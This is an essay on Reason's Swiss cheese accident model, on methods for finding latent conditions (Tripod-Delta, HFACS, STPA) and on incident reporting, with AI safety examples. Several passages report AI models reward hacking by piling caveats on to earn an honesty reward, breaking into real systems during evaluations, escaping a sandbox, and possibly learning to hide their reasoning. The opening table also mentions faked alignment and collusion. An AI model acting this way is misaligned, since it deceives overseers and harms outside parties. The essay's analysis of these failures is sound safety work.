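They then listed seven conditions that could make a technique fail, and argued case by case which techniques each condition would affect.

| Condition | Techniques it could defeat, according to Dung and Mai |
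|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI, possibly debate |
| AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, possibly iterated amplification |
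| AI systems collude with one another | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, possibly iterated amplification and Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow harmful task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging a piece of work is no easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

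Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have nearly the same weaknesses. All three are inexpensive because they fit the way companies already train models, and Dung and Mai think this fit also explains the overlap. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since only the last of the seven conditions clearly affects both. However, nobody has yet shown that debate works in a leading model.

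Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different ways from existing ones, even if it fails more often. The beta-factor model supports this conclusion. Suppose a company has one safeguard that fails once in 100 times. If it added a second that was just as reliable but shared half of the first one's failures, both would fail together about once in 200 times. If it instead added an independent safeguard that failed once in ten times, both would fail together once in 1,000 times, about a fifth as often.

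These judgements rest on argument, and Dung and Mai call them exploratory. They deliberately chose general conditions that might affect many techniques, so they were bound to find some overlap. Their table shows whether a condition might defeat a technique but not how likely that is, so nobody can calculate β from it. The table and text disagree in a few cases, for example on whether deception or collusion could defeat iterated amplification. They also left out monitoring, testing and other safeguards around a finished model, which are the layers companies can most easily combine.

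### Are the holes random?

Kroll and colleagues list the Swiss cheese model among the older ideas that safety science has moved beyond, because in it "failure is assumed to be random". They say this in a parenthesis and do not defend it. The claim is wrong about where Reason thought the holes came from, because he traced many of them to decisions made higher up.

The charge is stronger when applied to how the holes line up, because both of Reason's accounts leave the final coincidence largely to chance. In his 2000 article, the holes move, and an accident happens when they briefly line up. In his 1990 paper, resident pathogens cause an accident when they meet a trigger that nobody could foresee.

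Later writers have emphasised chance more. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe holes that move until they eventually line up, however many slices there are. They add, following other researchers, that this may take far longer than anyone will run the system. With three independent layers and a daily hazard, the wait averaged 2,700 years, which an owner could reasonably ignore, but a common cause reduced it to five and a half years.

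Reason's own theory suggests that failures can share a cause, because one latent condition can both provoke errors and weaken defences. For example, a budget cut might lead to both a skipped step and a missing check, so the two would tend to occur together. Williams and Yampolskiy describe another such process, in which a good safety record makes people complacent and they gradually stop following procedures. As complacency grows over years without accidents, it can weaken several defences at once.

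Kroll and colleagues make a stronger case when they criticise how organisations calculate risk. They write that organisations often multiply small probabilities of failure, some supplied by parts manufacturers, and then ignore the tiny result. Such figures usually assume proper maintenance. But an organisation that neglects one alarm is likely to neglect others, so the failures are not independent and multiplying their probabilities gives far too low a risk. Reason's drawing does not require this calculation, but its separate slices with scattered holes make the calculation look natural. Dung and Mai avoid the problem in their version by showing some holes in the same place in every slice.

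Kroll and colleagues also point out that accidents can happen even when every part works as intended. This objection is harder to answer by redrawing the holes. The picture can show some of these accidents, because a filter that meets its specification but was never designed for a certain kind of request still has a hole. But a slice can only stop a hazard or let it through, so the picture cannot show a defence that causes the accident. CrowdStrike's customers, for example, had installed Falcon as a defence against attackers, and it crashed their computers with no attacker involved.

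## Finding latent conditions before an accident

At any time in the five months before the crash, a CrowdStrike engineer could have found the mismatch by comparing the 21 input fields the template defined with the 20 values the sensor code supplied. Reason's idea that latent conditions can be found before an accident depends on many of them being like this one, visible to someone who has access to the system and knows where to look.

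### Four feedback loops

Reason thought that senior managers usually get poor information about safety. They get quick, clear information about production, but information about safety arrives irregularly and can be misleading, because whether a weakness hurts anyone in a given year depends largely on luck. A ferry company that never checks its bow doors may run on time for years without an accident. When an accident does happen, managers may still blame careless operators and point to the safety equipment they have bought.

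Reason's 1990 paper describes four feedback loops that could inform these managers. Loop 1 carries reports of accidents and injuries. Most organisations have it, but the reports arrive after the events that managers wanted to prevent. Loop 2 carries the results of auditing unsafe acts, which means watching how people work, but these usually go no higher than supervisors. Loops 3 and 4 would carry information about latent failures in working conditions and in the departments that create those conditions. He wrote that organisations rarely had either loop.

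In the hospital with one pharmacist at night, loop 1 would count the patients harmed by a wrong dose, and loop 2 would count the doses nurses gave without a second check. Loop 3 would show that nurses on the far ward are hurried and have nobody to ask. Loop 4 would show that the staffing office has posted the only pharmacist elsewhere. A manager could learn this from the roster before any nurse made a mistake.

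Reason preferred the later loops because of a distinction between types and tokens, which Patrick Hudson of Leiden University was the first to apply to accidents. Poor training is a type of failure, and its tokens might include a technician not knowing that a pump has two valves and a nurse misreading an unfamiliar chart. Better training could prevent both errors and many others that nobody has thought of, while a warning label on the pump would prevent only one. Reason called the habit of addressing unsafe acts one by one "tokenism".

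He cited work by the Swedish researcher Urban Kjellén as evidence that information matters. The work compared safe and unsafe companies that were otherwise similar. A good safety information system distinguished the two groups better than anything except top managers' concern with safety. But managers who care about safety may also be the ones who pay for good information, so the comparison does not show how much the information itself helped.

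### Tripod-Delta

In the late 1980s, Hudson, Reason and other researchers at Leiden and Manchester began trying to build the missing loops for the oil company Shell. Their method, Tripod-Delta, sorts a site's weaknesses into 11 general failure types. The signs in this table are illustrations and do not come from the method's checklists.

| General failure type | A sign that staff could check |
|---|---|
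| Hardware | Crews have waited months for a spare part |
| Design | Operators must climb on pipes to reach a valve |
| Maintenance management | Work on safety equipment is overdue |
| Procedures | The instructions describe a machine the site no longer has |
| Error-enforcing conditions | Shifts regularly run past 12 hours |
| Housekeeping | A known oil leak is still there after a month |
| Incompatible goals | Crews earn a bonus for finishing early |
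| Communication | The next shift cannot find the handover notes |
| Organisation | Two departments each think the other inspects a tank |
| Training | People do a task before anyone has taught them how |
| Defences | Protective equipment is missing |

People who know the work first help write a large bank of factual yes-or-no questions. A computer then draws about 20 questions for each failure type, and staff at the site answer them. The result is a bar chart, called a failure state profile, that shows how badly the site did on each type. Managers choose the worst two or three types, decide what to do about them, and repeat the exercise later with different questions to see whether the bars have shrunk.

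The scores are rough because each is based on a small sample of questions. If a site gives a bad answer to 8 of 20 questions on training, it scores 40 per cent, but a different 20 questions might easily have given a different score. The usual margin of error runs from about 20 to 60 per cent. The type of latent condition that scores worst in any one round may do so by chance, so managers have better reason to act on a type that scores badly in several rounds.

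Tripod-Delta gives managers the kind of general indicators Reason had asked for, which they can measure before an accident happens. He also wanted proof that sites with poor scores have more accidents. The best-known accounts of the method come from its developers, and independent proof would require a large study. If sites with good profiles average one serious accident every 20 years and sites with poor profiles average one every ten, researchers would have to follow about 95 sites of each kind for five years to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

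Organizations could count minor injuries, which are much more common than disasters but may have different causes. After an explosion killed 15 people at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, an independent panel found that the company had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that it was controlling the risk of major accidents at its American refineries.

### HFACS

Users of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, usually start with an accident that has already happened. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for American naval aviation in the 1990s, because Reason's model did not tell investigators what the holes in the cheese actually were. It has four levels:

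- Unsafe acts are the errors and violations of people at the front line.
- Preconditions include fatigue, poor communication and badly designed equipment.
- Unsafe supervision covers such things as a supervisor who pairs two inexperienced pilots.
- Organisational influences include budgets, procedures and the general climate of the organisation.

The levels contain 19 categories. A coder assigns each causal factor in an accident report to a level, then to a category within that level. After coding a few hundred accidents, an air force can see which categories recur and look for the same weaknesses in squadrons that have not had a crash.

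This works only if different coders put the same factor in the same category. Two people will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers often correct for chance with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if coders always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than they would by chance. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, uses the same scale.

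Ergai (2013), in *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, asked 125 trained coders to classify 95 causal factors from real accident and incident reports. Their agreement was acceptable on the four HFACS levels and lower, but still acceptable, on the 19 categories taken together. Agreement on five categories fell below the minimum standard: skill-based errors, decision errors, inadequate supervision, planned inappropriate operations and supervisory violations. The coders were safety professionals who had just attended a two-day HFACS workshop (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016). When they repeated the task two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier answers slightly better than they had agreed with each other.

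The weak categories matter more than their number suggests. Three of them are among the four categories at the supervision level, where an investigator would expect to find latent conditions. The other two are skill-based errors, which roughly correspond to Reason's slips and lapses, and decision errors, which roughly correspond to his mistakes. The chief officer who left the car deck at Zeebrugge made a skill-based error if he forgot about the doors, and a decision error if he judged that he need not wait. If a report includes only the fact that he left, the coder cannot tell which category applies.

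Results elsewhere vary. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a test in a small military air traffic control organisation, where both controllers and human factors specialists agreed little on the categories. Shappell and Wiegmann co-wrote the more favourable 2016 article, and its coders had just been trained, so an organisation that gives HFACS to busy staff should probably expect less agreement than that article reported.

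Agreement among coders is also not enough to show that they have found the latent conditions. *Letter to the Editor re: Evaluating the Reliability of the Human Factors Analysis Classification System* points out that investigators have seldom used HFACS during the original investigation. Coders have instead applied it afterwards to causes that someone else had identified. If the investigators never asked who drew up the roster, 125 coders can agree perfectly on how to classify the recorded causes and still miss the roster as a latent condition.

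Observers can avoid this problem by collecting their own data before anyone is hurt. In *Proactive Safety Management in Trauma Care*, Cohen, Cabrera and colleagues (2018) used HFACS to classify 1,137 disruptions to work that observers had recorded while 65 patients received emergency treatment. Three analysts reached a kappa of 0.68, which would mean they agreed about 74 per cent of the time if chance agreement was 20 per cent. The study shows that people can use HFACS on ordinary working days, but it does not show that the disruptions lead to deaths.

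### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, needs neither an accident nor a working system. Nancy Leveson, who had investigated the Therac-25, developed it because she thinks most accidents in complex software-based systems start with unsafe interactions and poor control, not with a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) describes four steps:

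1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back.
3. They take each command, or control action, and ask when it would be unsafe.
4. They work out what could bring about each unsafe control action, and write constraints to prevent it.

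Anthropic's cybersecurity exercises, in which a test network was online by mistake, can illustrate the third step. The loss is harm to outsiders, and one control action is disconnecting the test machine from the internet. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) has a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong.

| The control action is | What that would mean here |
|---|---|
| Absent | Nobody disconnects the machine |
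| Incorrect | Someone disconnects a different machine |
| Mistimed | The disconnection comes after the model has started work |
| In the wrong order | A later step in the setup restores the connection |
| Prolonged | The machine stays offline for so long that monitors cannot collect its logs |
| Stopped early | Someone reconnects the machine while the model is still working |

In the fourth step, the analysts would ask why people might fail to disconnect the machine. One possible answer is that two companies misunderstand whose job it is. The method would have prompted useful questions even without the hindsight that makes this answer easy to think of now. Because the control structure has to include feedback, an analyst would have had to ask how the evaluators knew that the machine was offline.

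*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI system that helps engineers carry out STPA by using a language model to search for hazards. The analysis looks for unsafe control actions in the software around the model and identifies problems that a better model would not fix. The software might call the model without logging the call, or email a report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. It might also attribute two documents to the wrong versions of the model, or use rules for the model that change from one run to the next.

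The missing log entry is a latent condition. It does no harm while the tool gives sound advice, but it matters when an engineer finds a dangerous recommendation and cannot trace its source. The remedy is a constraint that anyone can test, such as requiring the software to record each call before it uses the answer.

Constraints can also make people recheck safeguards when circumstances change. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that safeguards should always match the abilities of the AI model they protect against. If the model outgrows them, the mismatch should be detected, and then either the safeguards strengthened or the model restricted. A similar rule at the warehouse would have required somebody to recheck the sprinklers before the mattresses arrived. The rule is harder to follow for AI because a new model's abilities are harder to measure than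 fire load.

Leveson and John Thomas claim in their 2018 handbook that, in comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, and many more. In some cases, they say, the system had been in a real accident that the analysts did not know about, and only those using STPA identified its cause. This is the right kind of test for Reason's worry, because the analysts could not rely on hindsight. But Leveson and Thomas developed the method, and a longer list of scenarios is not always better, since engineers have to work on each one. An independent trial would also need to count the serious problems that STPA missed.

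Analysts can use STPA to find specific weaknesses in a system's design before an accident happens. STPA does not produce the general indicators that Reason wanted, because each analysis covers only one system.

### The audit of training environments

In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. The model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer", even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding more and more caveats. The process resembled Reason's loop 2, because staff noticed bad behaviour and then looked for its source in the training environments.

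By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and flaws were accumulating. Staff also found that errors in the surrounding software had caused some training runs to reward or penalise the model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide what it is thinking.

In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and wrote a specification for rewards and environments, while the people responsible for each environment tested and repaired it. During the freeze the company flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings, and put them back only after repair. This comes close to Reason's loops 3 and 4, because staff examined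 the conditions that shape behaviour without waiting for each one to produce a misbehaving model.

Anthropic later found that human reviewers had dismissed some of the audit's correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use for longer. The automated checks also missed other flaws, though the company has not said how many.

Two separate reviews could give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose an automated monitor finds 100 flawed environments, a team of people working independently finds 60, and 40 are on both lists. The monitor has found two-thirds of the team's 60. If it has also found two-thirds of all flawed environments, there are about 150. The two reviews together have found 120, so about 30 remain unfound. The true number would be higher if the monitor and the team tended to miss the same flaws, as related safeguards often do.

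Where people search also limits what they find. Anthropic ran a large security programme in the same months and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The company later acknowledged that this effort had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside firms, which is where the open internet connection was.

### Looking for the condition or waiting for the event

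Anthropic found its six harmful runs by searching 141,006 transcripts, and not just a sample as it usually did. If a reviewer reads n transcripts chosen at random from N, and k of them contain an incident, the chance of including at least one is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^k

A reviewer who reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random from 141,006, six of which contain an incident, has a 4.2 per cent chance of finding at least one of the six. The reviewer would have to read about 15,400 transcripts for an even chance, and about 55,400 for a 95 per cent chance. If all 1,000 transcripts were clean, the 3/n rule, where n is the number of transcripts read, would give an upper limit of 0.3 per cent on the share of runs with an incident, about 70 times the rate Anthropic found.

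An engineer could instead have tested whether the machines could reach the internet. One test might have revealed the misconfiguration before any model started work, whereas transcripts exist only after the runs. Even a test that detected an open connection only half the time would have been about 12 times as likely to reveal the problem as reading 1,000 transcripts, because the connection was always open and the harmful behaviour was rare.

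Anthropic likewise wrote that careful checks of every route to the internet would have helped expose the problem sooner. It now asks its partners to verify that the test machine is isolated before every evaluation. It also wants them to confirm that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.

When Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, it also looked first for the latent condition, in this case internet access. A scan for signs of access, such as public web addresses, narrowed them to 9.2 million. Claude then reviewed those for harmful actions.

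Inspection works only if someone thinks to inspect the right thing. Both companies believed that the machines were offline, so they saw no need to check. Testing the settings would also not have revealed the unknown software flaw that let OpenAI's models escape their sandbox. Someone who reads transcripts is unlikely to find any particular incident, but may notice a kind of problem that nobody had thought to check for.

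### Acting on a warning

A discovery helps only if it reaches someone who understands it and can act on it. Reason borrowed a classification from the American sociologist Ron Westrum, who distinguished three ways organisations respond to bad news about safety. Some deny it by punishing the person who reports it or disputing what that person saw. Others repair the local problem and ignore what it implies elsewhere. The best ones reform, which means they look for the problem everywhere and may reorganise themselves because of it.

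The ferry company's managers came close to denial when they refused to fit a warning light. Anthropic carried out a reform when it rebuilt its training software. The Anthropic reviewers who dismissed correct warnings were presumably not hiding anything, but their mistake had the same effect as disputing an observer's word. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the company's response in early July did not learn how significant those signs were.

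### What incident reports ask about causes

AI laws now require some developers to report serious incidents, but they mostly cover harm that has already happened, as in Reason's loop 1. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares these laws' reporting requirements.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The reporting system must collect the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The law does not include a separate question about causes. A New York law that takes effect in January 2027 uses the same definition of an incident.

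The Californian definition includes one kind of event that may not have hurt anyone yet, in which a model deceives its developer to escape control and so makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Anthropic's models broke into real companies' systems without injuring anyone, so Anthropic would probably not have had to report the break-ins.

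The European Union's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident leaves out near misses. Sidhu and colleagues write that developers use the European Commission's template to report what went wrong and the likely cause, then give the definite root cause in a final report. The EU has postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring, until December 2027 or later.

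Asking for causes in stages is sensible because investigators can usually name whoever or whatever acted last within days of an accident, while the upstream causes take longer to find. Anthropic changed its diagnosis considerably between July and September. But a developer could truthfully answer the Commission's two questions by writing that the model had misunderstood its instructions, since neither question directs attention to staffing, deadlines or an earlier decision to skip a test.

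The OECD has proposed a more specific reporting framework as a common standard, though it is not a law. The framework separates direct causes from contributing factors, offers categories such as human error and excessive reliance on AI, and lets the reporter describe failures in the data, the model or the wider system.

### Near misses

Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers in the United States can report a near miss to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. The reports are voluntary and confidential. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation, so reporters risk little by describing their own mistakes.

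A single report can establish that a hazard exists. If a pilot explains that two taxiways have similar signs and that he nearly took the wrong one, the airport can change the signs without waiting for a collision. The number of separate incidents that pilots report is also a minimum for the number that occurred.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) cites NASA's warning that the reports it collects cannot be used to estimate how often incidents occur or to establish a stable trend. Suppose pilots have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 10 per cent of them. The next year they have 800, but a publicity campaign persuades them to report 20 per cent. The number of reports rises from 100 to 160, although flying has become safer.

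AI has no widely used equivalent, according to Sidhu and colleagues. People would be a useful source of reports, because one study that Sidhu and colleagues cite found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in cloud services for generative AI. Public collections exist, but they depend on what someone chose to disclose. Kumar and colleagues assembled 487 records of events involving AI agents. In 336 of them a generative AI system itself acted, and 24 per cent of those 336 involved real harm. When they removed the ten largest sources, that share rose to 40 per cent, so it depends heavily on who publishes and does not show how often agent failures cause harm.

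Developers could do better than NASA here because they can record every run, including those in which nothing went wrong. Anthropic could therefore report a rate rather than just a count, although its first search had left out the transcripts containing the January break-in.

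## The argument for putting safety effort upstream

Organisations can find some latent conditions before an accident, but the people who look for them could be doing other safety work, such as supervising crews or testing alarms. Reason argued in his 1990 paper that looking for latent conditions would be a better use of their time. The argument runs as follows:

- Most of the causes of accidents in complex systems lie upstream.
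- One upstream flaw can lead to many different unsafe acts.
- Nobody can foresee all the triggers, but people who know a system well can assess its latent conditions.
- Safety specialists would therefore achieve more by removing latent conditions than by trying to prevent active failures.

In 1990, Reason recommended shifting safety effort upstream, towards design and management. Specialists had until then worked mostly on the controls and displays that operators use, and he thought this addressed only a small, visible part of the problem. Because his recommendation was relative to that starting point, it does not follow that the next pound is always best spent upstream. A company that has already improved its designs and management might gain more from a new alarm.

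In his 2000 article for doctors, Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes, which people can swat one at a time but which keep coming. He recommended both "more effective defences" and draining the swamps where the mosquitoes breed, with the swamps standing for latent conditions. Defences, like a mosquito net, leave the latent conditions in place, but they work immediately and also protect against failures from conditions that nobody has found.

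### One flaw, many errors

Reason's claim that one flaw can lead to many errors depends on his distinction between types, such as poor training, and tokens, such as a nurse's misreading of a chart. At each level of an organisation, one problem can cause several more at the level below. Poor training might leave a nurse short of time, unsure of her equipment or unaware of a danger, and each of these can lead to several unsafe acts. If she is short of time, she might misread a label, skip a check or pick up the wrong chart. If each problem leads to five others, one flaw in training produces 25 unsafe acts two levels down.

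Better training would not necessarily prevent all 25, because a nurse whose roster leaves her short of time will still hurry.

In 1796 the astronomer Nevil Maskelyne dismissed his assistant, Kinnebrook, because their observations did not match. This dealt with one instance of the error but not with the general type. Woods and Cook describe how another astronomer, Friedrich Bessel, later studied the problem and found wide differences among observers. The method required observers to combine what they heard from a pendulum clock with what they saw through a telescope, so the next assistant would have had the same difficulty. Astronomers made progress by changing their instruments and methods.

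Reason's 2000 article cites a similar finding from aircraft maintenance, where about 90 per cent of quality lapses were blameless. If so, a manager who relied on discipline could do nothing about those lapses.

Even so, an upstream repair can cost more than it is worth. Suppose poor training at a factory leads to 30 kinds of error, all equally harmful, and a new £20,000 course would prevent half of them, at about £1,330 each. A warning label costs £1,000 and prevents one kind, so labels are cheaper. But staff can write labels only for errors they have thought of. If they can foresee ten, they should buy ten labels and then consider the course, which would prevent about ten of the other 20 for £2,000 each. If one kind of error does most of the harm, its label should come first.

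The case for working upstream is therefore stronger when people can foresee few of the errors. Reason thought that most unsafe acts were unforeseeable and that some were quite bizarre. Woods and Cook are a little more hopeful, writing that researchers can often predict what kind of error people will make, though they are poor at predicting when or how often. For example, anyone who saw two identical levers side by side in a bomber's cockpit could have guessed that a busy pilot would sometimes pull the wrong one.

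### Root causes in nuclear plants

Reason cited figures from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, to support the claim that most causes lie upstream. In 1985 the institute analysed 180 reports of significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, and identified 387 root causes. It classed 52 per cent as human performance problems and 33 per cent as design deficiencies, and divided the human performance problems into smaller groups. The table converts the figures for these groups into shares of all root causes.

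| Root cause | Share of all 387 |
|---|---|
| Deficient design | 33% |
| Deficient procedures or documents | 22% |
| Lack of knowledge or training | 9% |
| Failure to follow procedures | 8% |
| Deficient manufacturing | 7% |
| Deficient planning or scheduling | 5% |
| Miscommunication | 3% |
| Supervision, policy and other human performance problems | 4% |
| External causes | 3% |
| Other or unknown | 5% |

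Reason concluded that people had created at least 92 per cent of the root causes, but that operators had initiated only about 8 per cent. He did not explain the second figure, but he seems to have counted only failures to follow procedures as the operators' share. In the table, these failures made up 16 per cent of the human performance problems, which were 52 per cent of all root causes, so they accounted for 8.3 per cent of the total.

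The operators' true share could be lower or higher. Maintenance staff also fail to follow procedures, so operators may not have been responsible for some of these 32 or so causes. But operators probably contributed to some of the miscommunication and some of the errors that the institute attributed to lack of knowledge. If they were responsible for every cause in those two groups, their share would be 21 per cent. About 70 per cent of the causes would still lie upstream, so Reason's conclusion would still hold.

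The categories are a bigger problem. If an operator opened the wrong valve because the instructions were wrong, the institute would presumably have recorded a deficient procedure. That is sensible if the aim is to correct the instructions, but it means the analysts had already traced many errors upstream before they counted them. Each event also had about two root causes on average. If the 32 failures to follow procedures all came from different events, they contributed to 18 per cent of the 180 events.

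Reason also cited two studies in which maintenance errors played a major part in nuclear plant events. Simple omissions, such as skipping a step, were the largest group of human problems. He counted maintenance errors as latent failures, but a mechanic who forgets a valve is upstream only in the sense that the mistake comes before the accident. A checklist fixed to the pump might prevent that omission better than any change at head office.

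### How often design contributes

Other researchers have tried to measure how often design contributes to accidents. Kinnersley and Roelen's *The contribution of design to accidents* (2007) and later studies by Lopez, Love and their colleagues gave figures of about 50 to 90 per cent for several branches of engineering.

People in dangerous industries quote the same range for the share of accidents due to human failure. Both claims can be true, because most accidents have several causes. If better design could have prevented 80 accidents out of 100, and better work by operators could also have prevented 80, then at least 60 could have been prevented either way. The percentages do not show whether to redesign the machine or retrain the operator to prevent those accidents.

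In *The Role of Design Issues in Work-Related Fatal Injury in Australia*, Driscoll, Harrison and colleagues (2008) studied coroners' records of deaths at work over two years from July 2000. They judged that design had definitely or probably contributed to 77 of 210 deaths, or 37 per cent, and possibly to another 29. Typical problems were machines without proper guards and vehicles without protection for the driver if they rolled over. The figure may be lower partly because of the kind of accident, since a fall from a roof involves less engineering than a fault in a reactor. It also depends on how much evidence the researchers required, and rises to 50 per cent if the possible cases are included.

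### Where to stop looking

Any such percentage depends on how far back the investigator looks. Suppose a nurse gives a wrong dose because she is hurrying, she is hurrying because the ward is short of staff, and the ward is short of staff because the hospital cut its budget. An investigator who stops at the hurry has one active failure and one upstream cause, so half the causes lie upstream. Another who continues to the budget finds three-quarters there. In general, tracing an active failure back through k earlier causes gives

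upstream share = k/(k + 1)

and nine steps are enough to reach 90 per cent.

According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason noted that almost any accident analysis would reveal latent conditions, and that deeper investigations would find more of them. Woods and Cook, by contrast, describe investigators who stop too early, as soon as they find the person closest to the accident who could have acted differently.

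Over time, accounts of Chernobyl have moved the main causes upstream, from the operators' actions to the reactor's design. In 1992 an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised its report on the accident. It gave much more weight to the design, especially the control rods, and accepted that some of the acts it had called violations had broken no rule in force at the time. Reason still wrote in 2000 that the operators had violated plant procedures and switched off one safety system after another. Kroll and colleagues go further than the advisory group and write that the investigation found no departure from procedure by the operators. That is too generous to the operators, because the advisory group still criticised how they had run the reactor. But their actions were the same in every account, and the balance of causes changed because investigators learned more about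 the design.

In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, an essay for a volume in Reason's honour, Hopkins (2023) accepts that every accident has, in one sense, an infinite number of causes. An injured worker would have escaped injury by staying at home that day, for example, but knowing this helps no one. Hopkins therefore argues that investigators should concentrate on causes that somebody can control.

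Hopkins's rule is good advice, but it weakens the claim that most causes lie upstream. If the list of causes has no natural end, nobody can say what share of them is upstream. The rule supports only the weaker claim that some upstream causes are worth correcting. Which causes are worth correcting also depends on who reads the investigator's report, because a ward sister, unlike a health minister, cannot change the hospital's budget.

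Reason himself came to think that investigators might be looking too far back for causes. In his 1997 book, quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze, he wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards errors distant in time and place from the accident. Young and colleagues later warned that an inquiry based on his model could become a "witch-hunt for the latent offenders", even when the main cause was an ordinary front-line error.

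In 2006 Reason reviewed the Swiss cheese model for Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, with Jean Pariès and Erik Hollnagel, one of the model's best-known critics. They acknowledged that no experiment could refute the model. If an investigator can fit any accident to it, then fitting another one is no evidence that upstream work prevents more accidents than other work. Reason wrote in 2008 that practical usefulness mattered more than a single right view of accidents. Judging usefulness would require comparing places that spent their money upstream with similar places that spent it on supervision or alarms.

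### Weaknesses without accidents

Investigators usually visit places that have had accidents, so they rarely learn how common the same weaknesses are elsewhere. According to *James Reason's Swiss Cheese Model*, a textbook chapter, Reason emphasised that all organisations have latent conditions. Woods and Cook agree, and add that these conditions rarely combine to cause an accident.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 chemical plants, ten have a serious accident in a given year. Inspectors who examine only those ten find overdue maintenance at nine and treat it as a major cause, but 800 of the other 990 plants also have overdue maintenance.

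| | Accident | No accident | Share with an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance overdue | 9 | 800 | 1.1% |
| Maintenance up to date | 1 | 190 | 0.5% |

Plants with overdue maintenance have roughly twice the accident risk of the others here, a much smaller difference than "nine out of ten accidents" suggests. If overdue maintenance causes the extra accidents, bringing all 809 plants up to date would prevent about five a year, or one for every 170 plants. If 891 of the 990 safe plants had also been behind on maintenance, the proportion would be the same in both groups, and the inspectors would have no reason to think that maintenance mattered.

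Reason could answer with his comparison to heart disease. Most people with high blood pressure will not have a heart attack this year, but doctors still treat it because treatment lowers the risk and the pills are cheap. Similarly, a latent condition can be worth removing even if it seldom causes an accident. But anyone who proposes removing it must know roughly how much it raises the risk and what the work would cost, and an investigator can't learn either of these by visiting only the site of an accident.

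### Choosing with hindsight

Knowing how an event turned out also changes how people judge what came before it. In one experiment that Woods and Cook describe, anaesthetists read accounts of identical care and rated it as substandard when the outcome was bad but acceptable when there was no serious harm. In other experiments, people who knew the outcome of an event thought it had been more likely than people who did not know it did, even after the researchers had warned them about this effect.

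Judgments of designers and managers are as prone to hindsight bias as judgments of anaesthetists. After a ship sinks, someone may think it was reckless to leave out a warning light, although the same person might have thought the decision reasonable the week before.

Hopkins replies that the danger of hindsight depends on the purpose of the investigation. Hindsight can be unfair to someone accused of negligence, but if the aim is to prevent another accident, it helps to know things that nobody knew at the time. He makes this point against Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who questions the value of looking back at accidents because the past does not fully determine the future. Hopkins argues that investigators need only find something that would have prevented this accident and might prevent others like it, which does not require them to predict the future.

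Hopkins is right that hindsight can reveal a real weakness. But hindsight is less useful for deciding how much to spend on fixing it, because the experiments suggest that people will overestimate how likely the accident was. A manager who thinks a fire is ten times as likely as it is may approve a repair that costs ten times too much, leaving less money for weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. Insisting that the investigation is not about blame does not remove this bias.

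### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA, has criticised the Swiss cheese model more harshly. Larouzee and Le Coze report that she regards it as a new version of the 1930s domino model, in which each event triggers the next. Hopkins has a good reply, which is that unlike a falling domino, which topples its neighbour, a failed barrier is not enough to cause an accident, because the next barrier normally holds.

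Her argument that accidents can happen even when no part has failed is harder to answer. NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because the lander's legs jolted as they unfolded. The sensors in the legs registered the jolt, as engineers knew they might. The software was written to shut down the engines when the sensors signalled a landing, so it shut them down about 40 metres above the ground. An inspector who tested the legs, sensors and software separately against their own requirements could have passed all three.

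This undermines any attempt to measure safety by counting defective parts or bad decisions. Reason's advice to work upstream still holds, because the mismatch existed before the launch and only the designers could have corrected it. He later used the term "latent condition" for this kind of problem. Leveson's point mainly changes what people should look for, because they have to examine how the parts affect one another.

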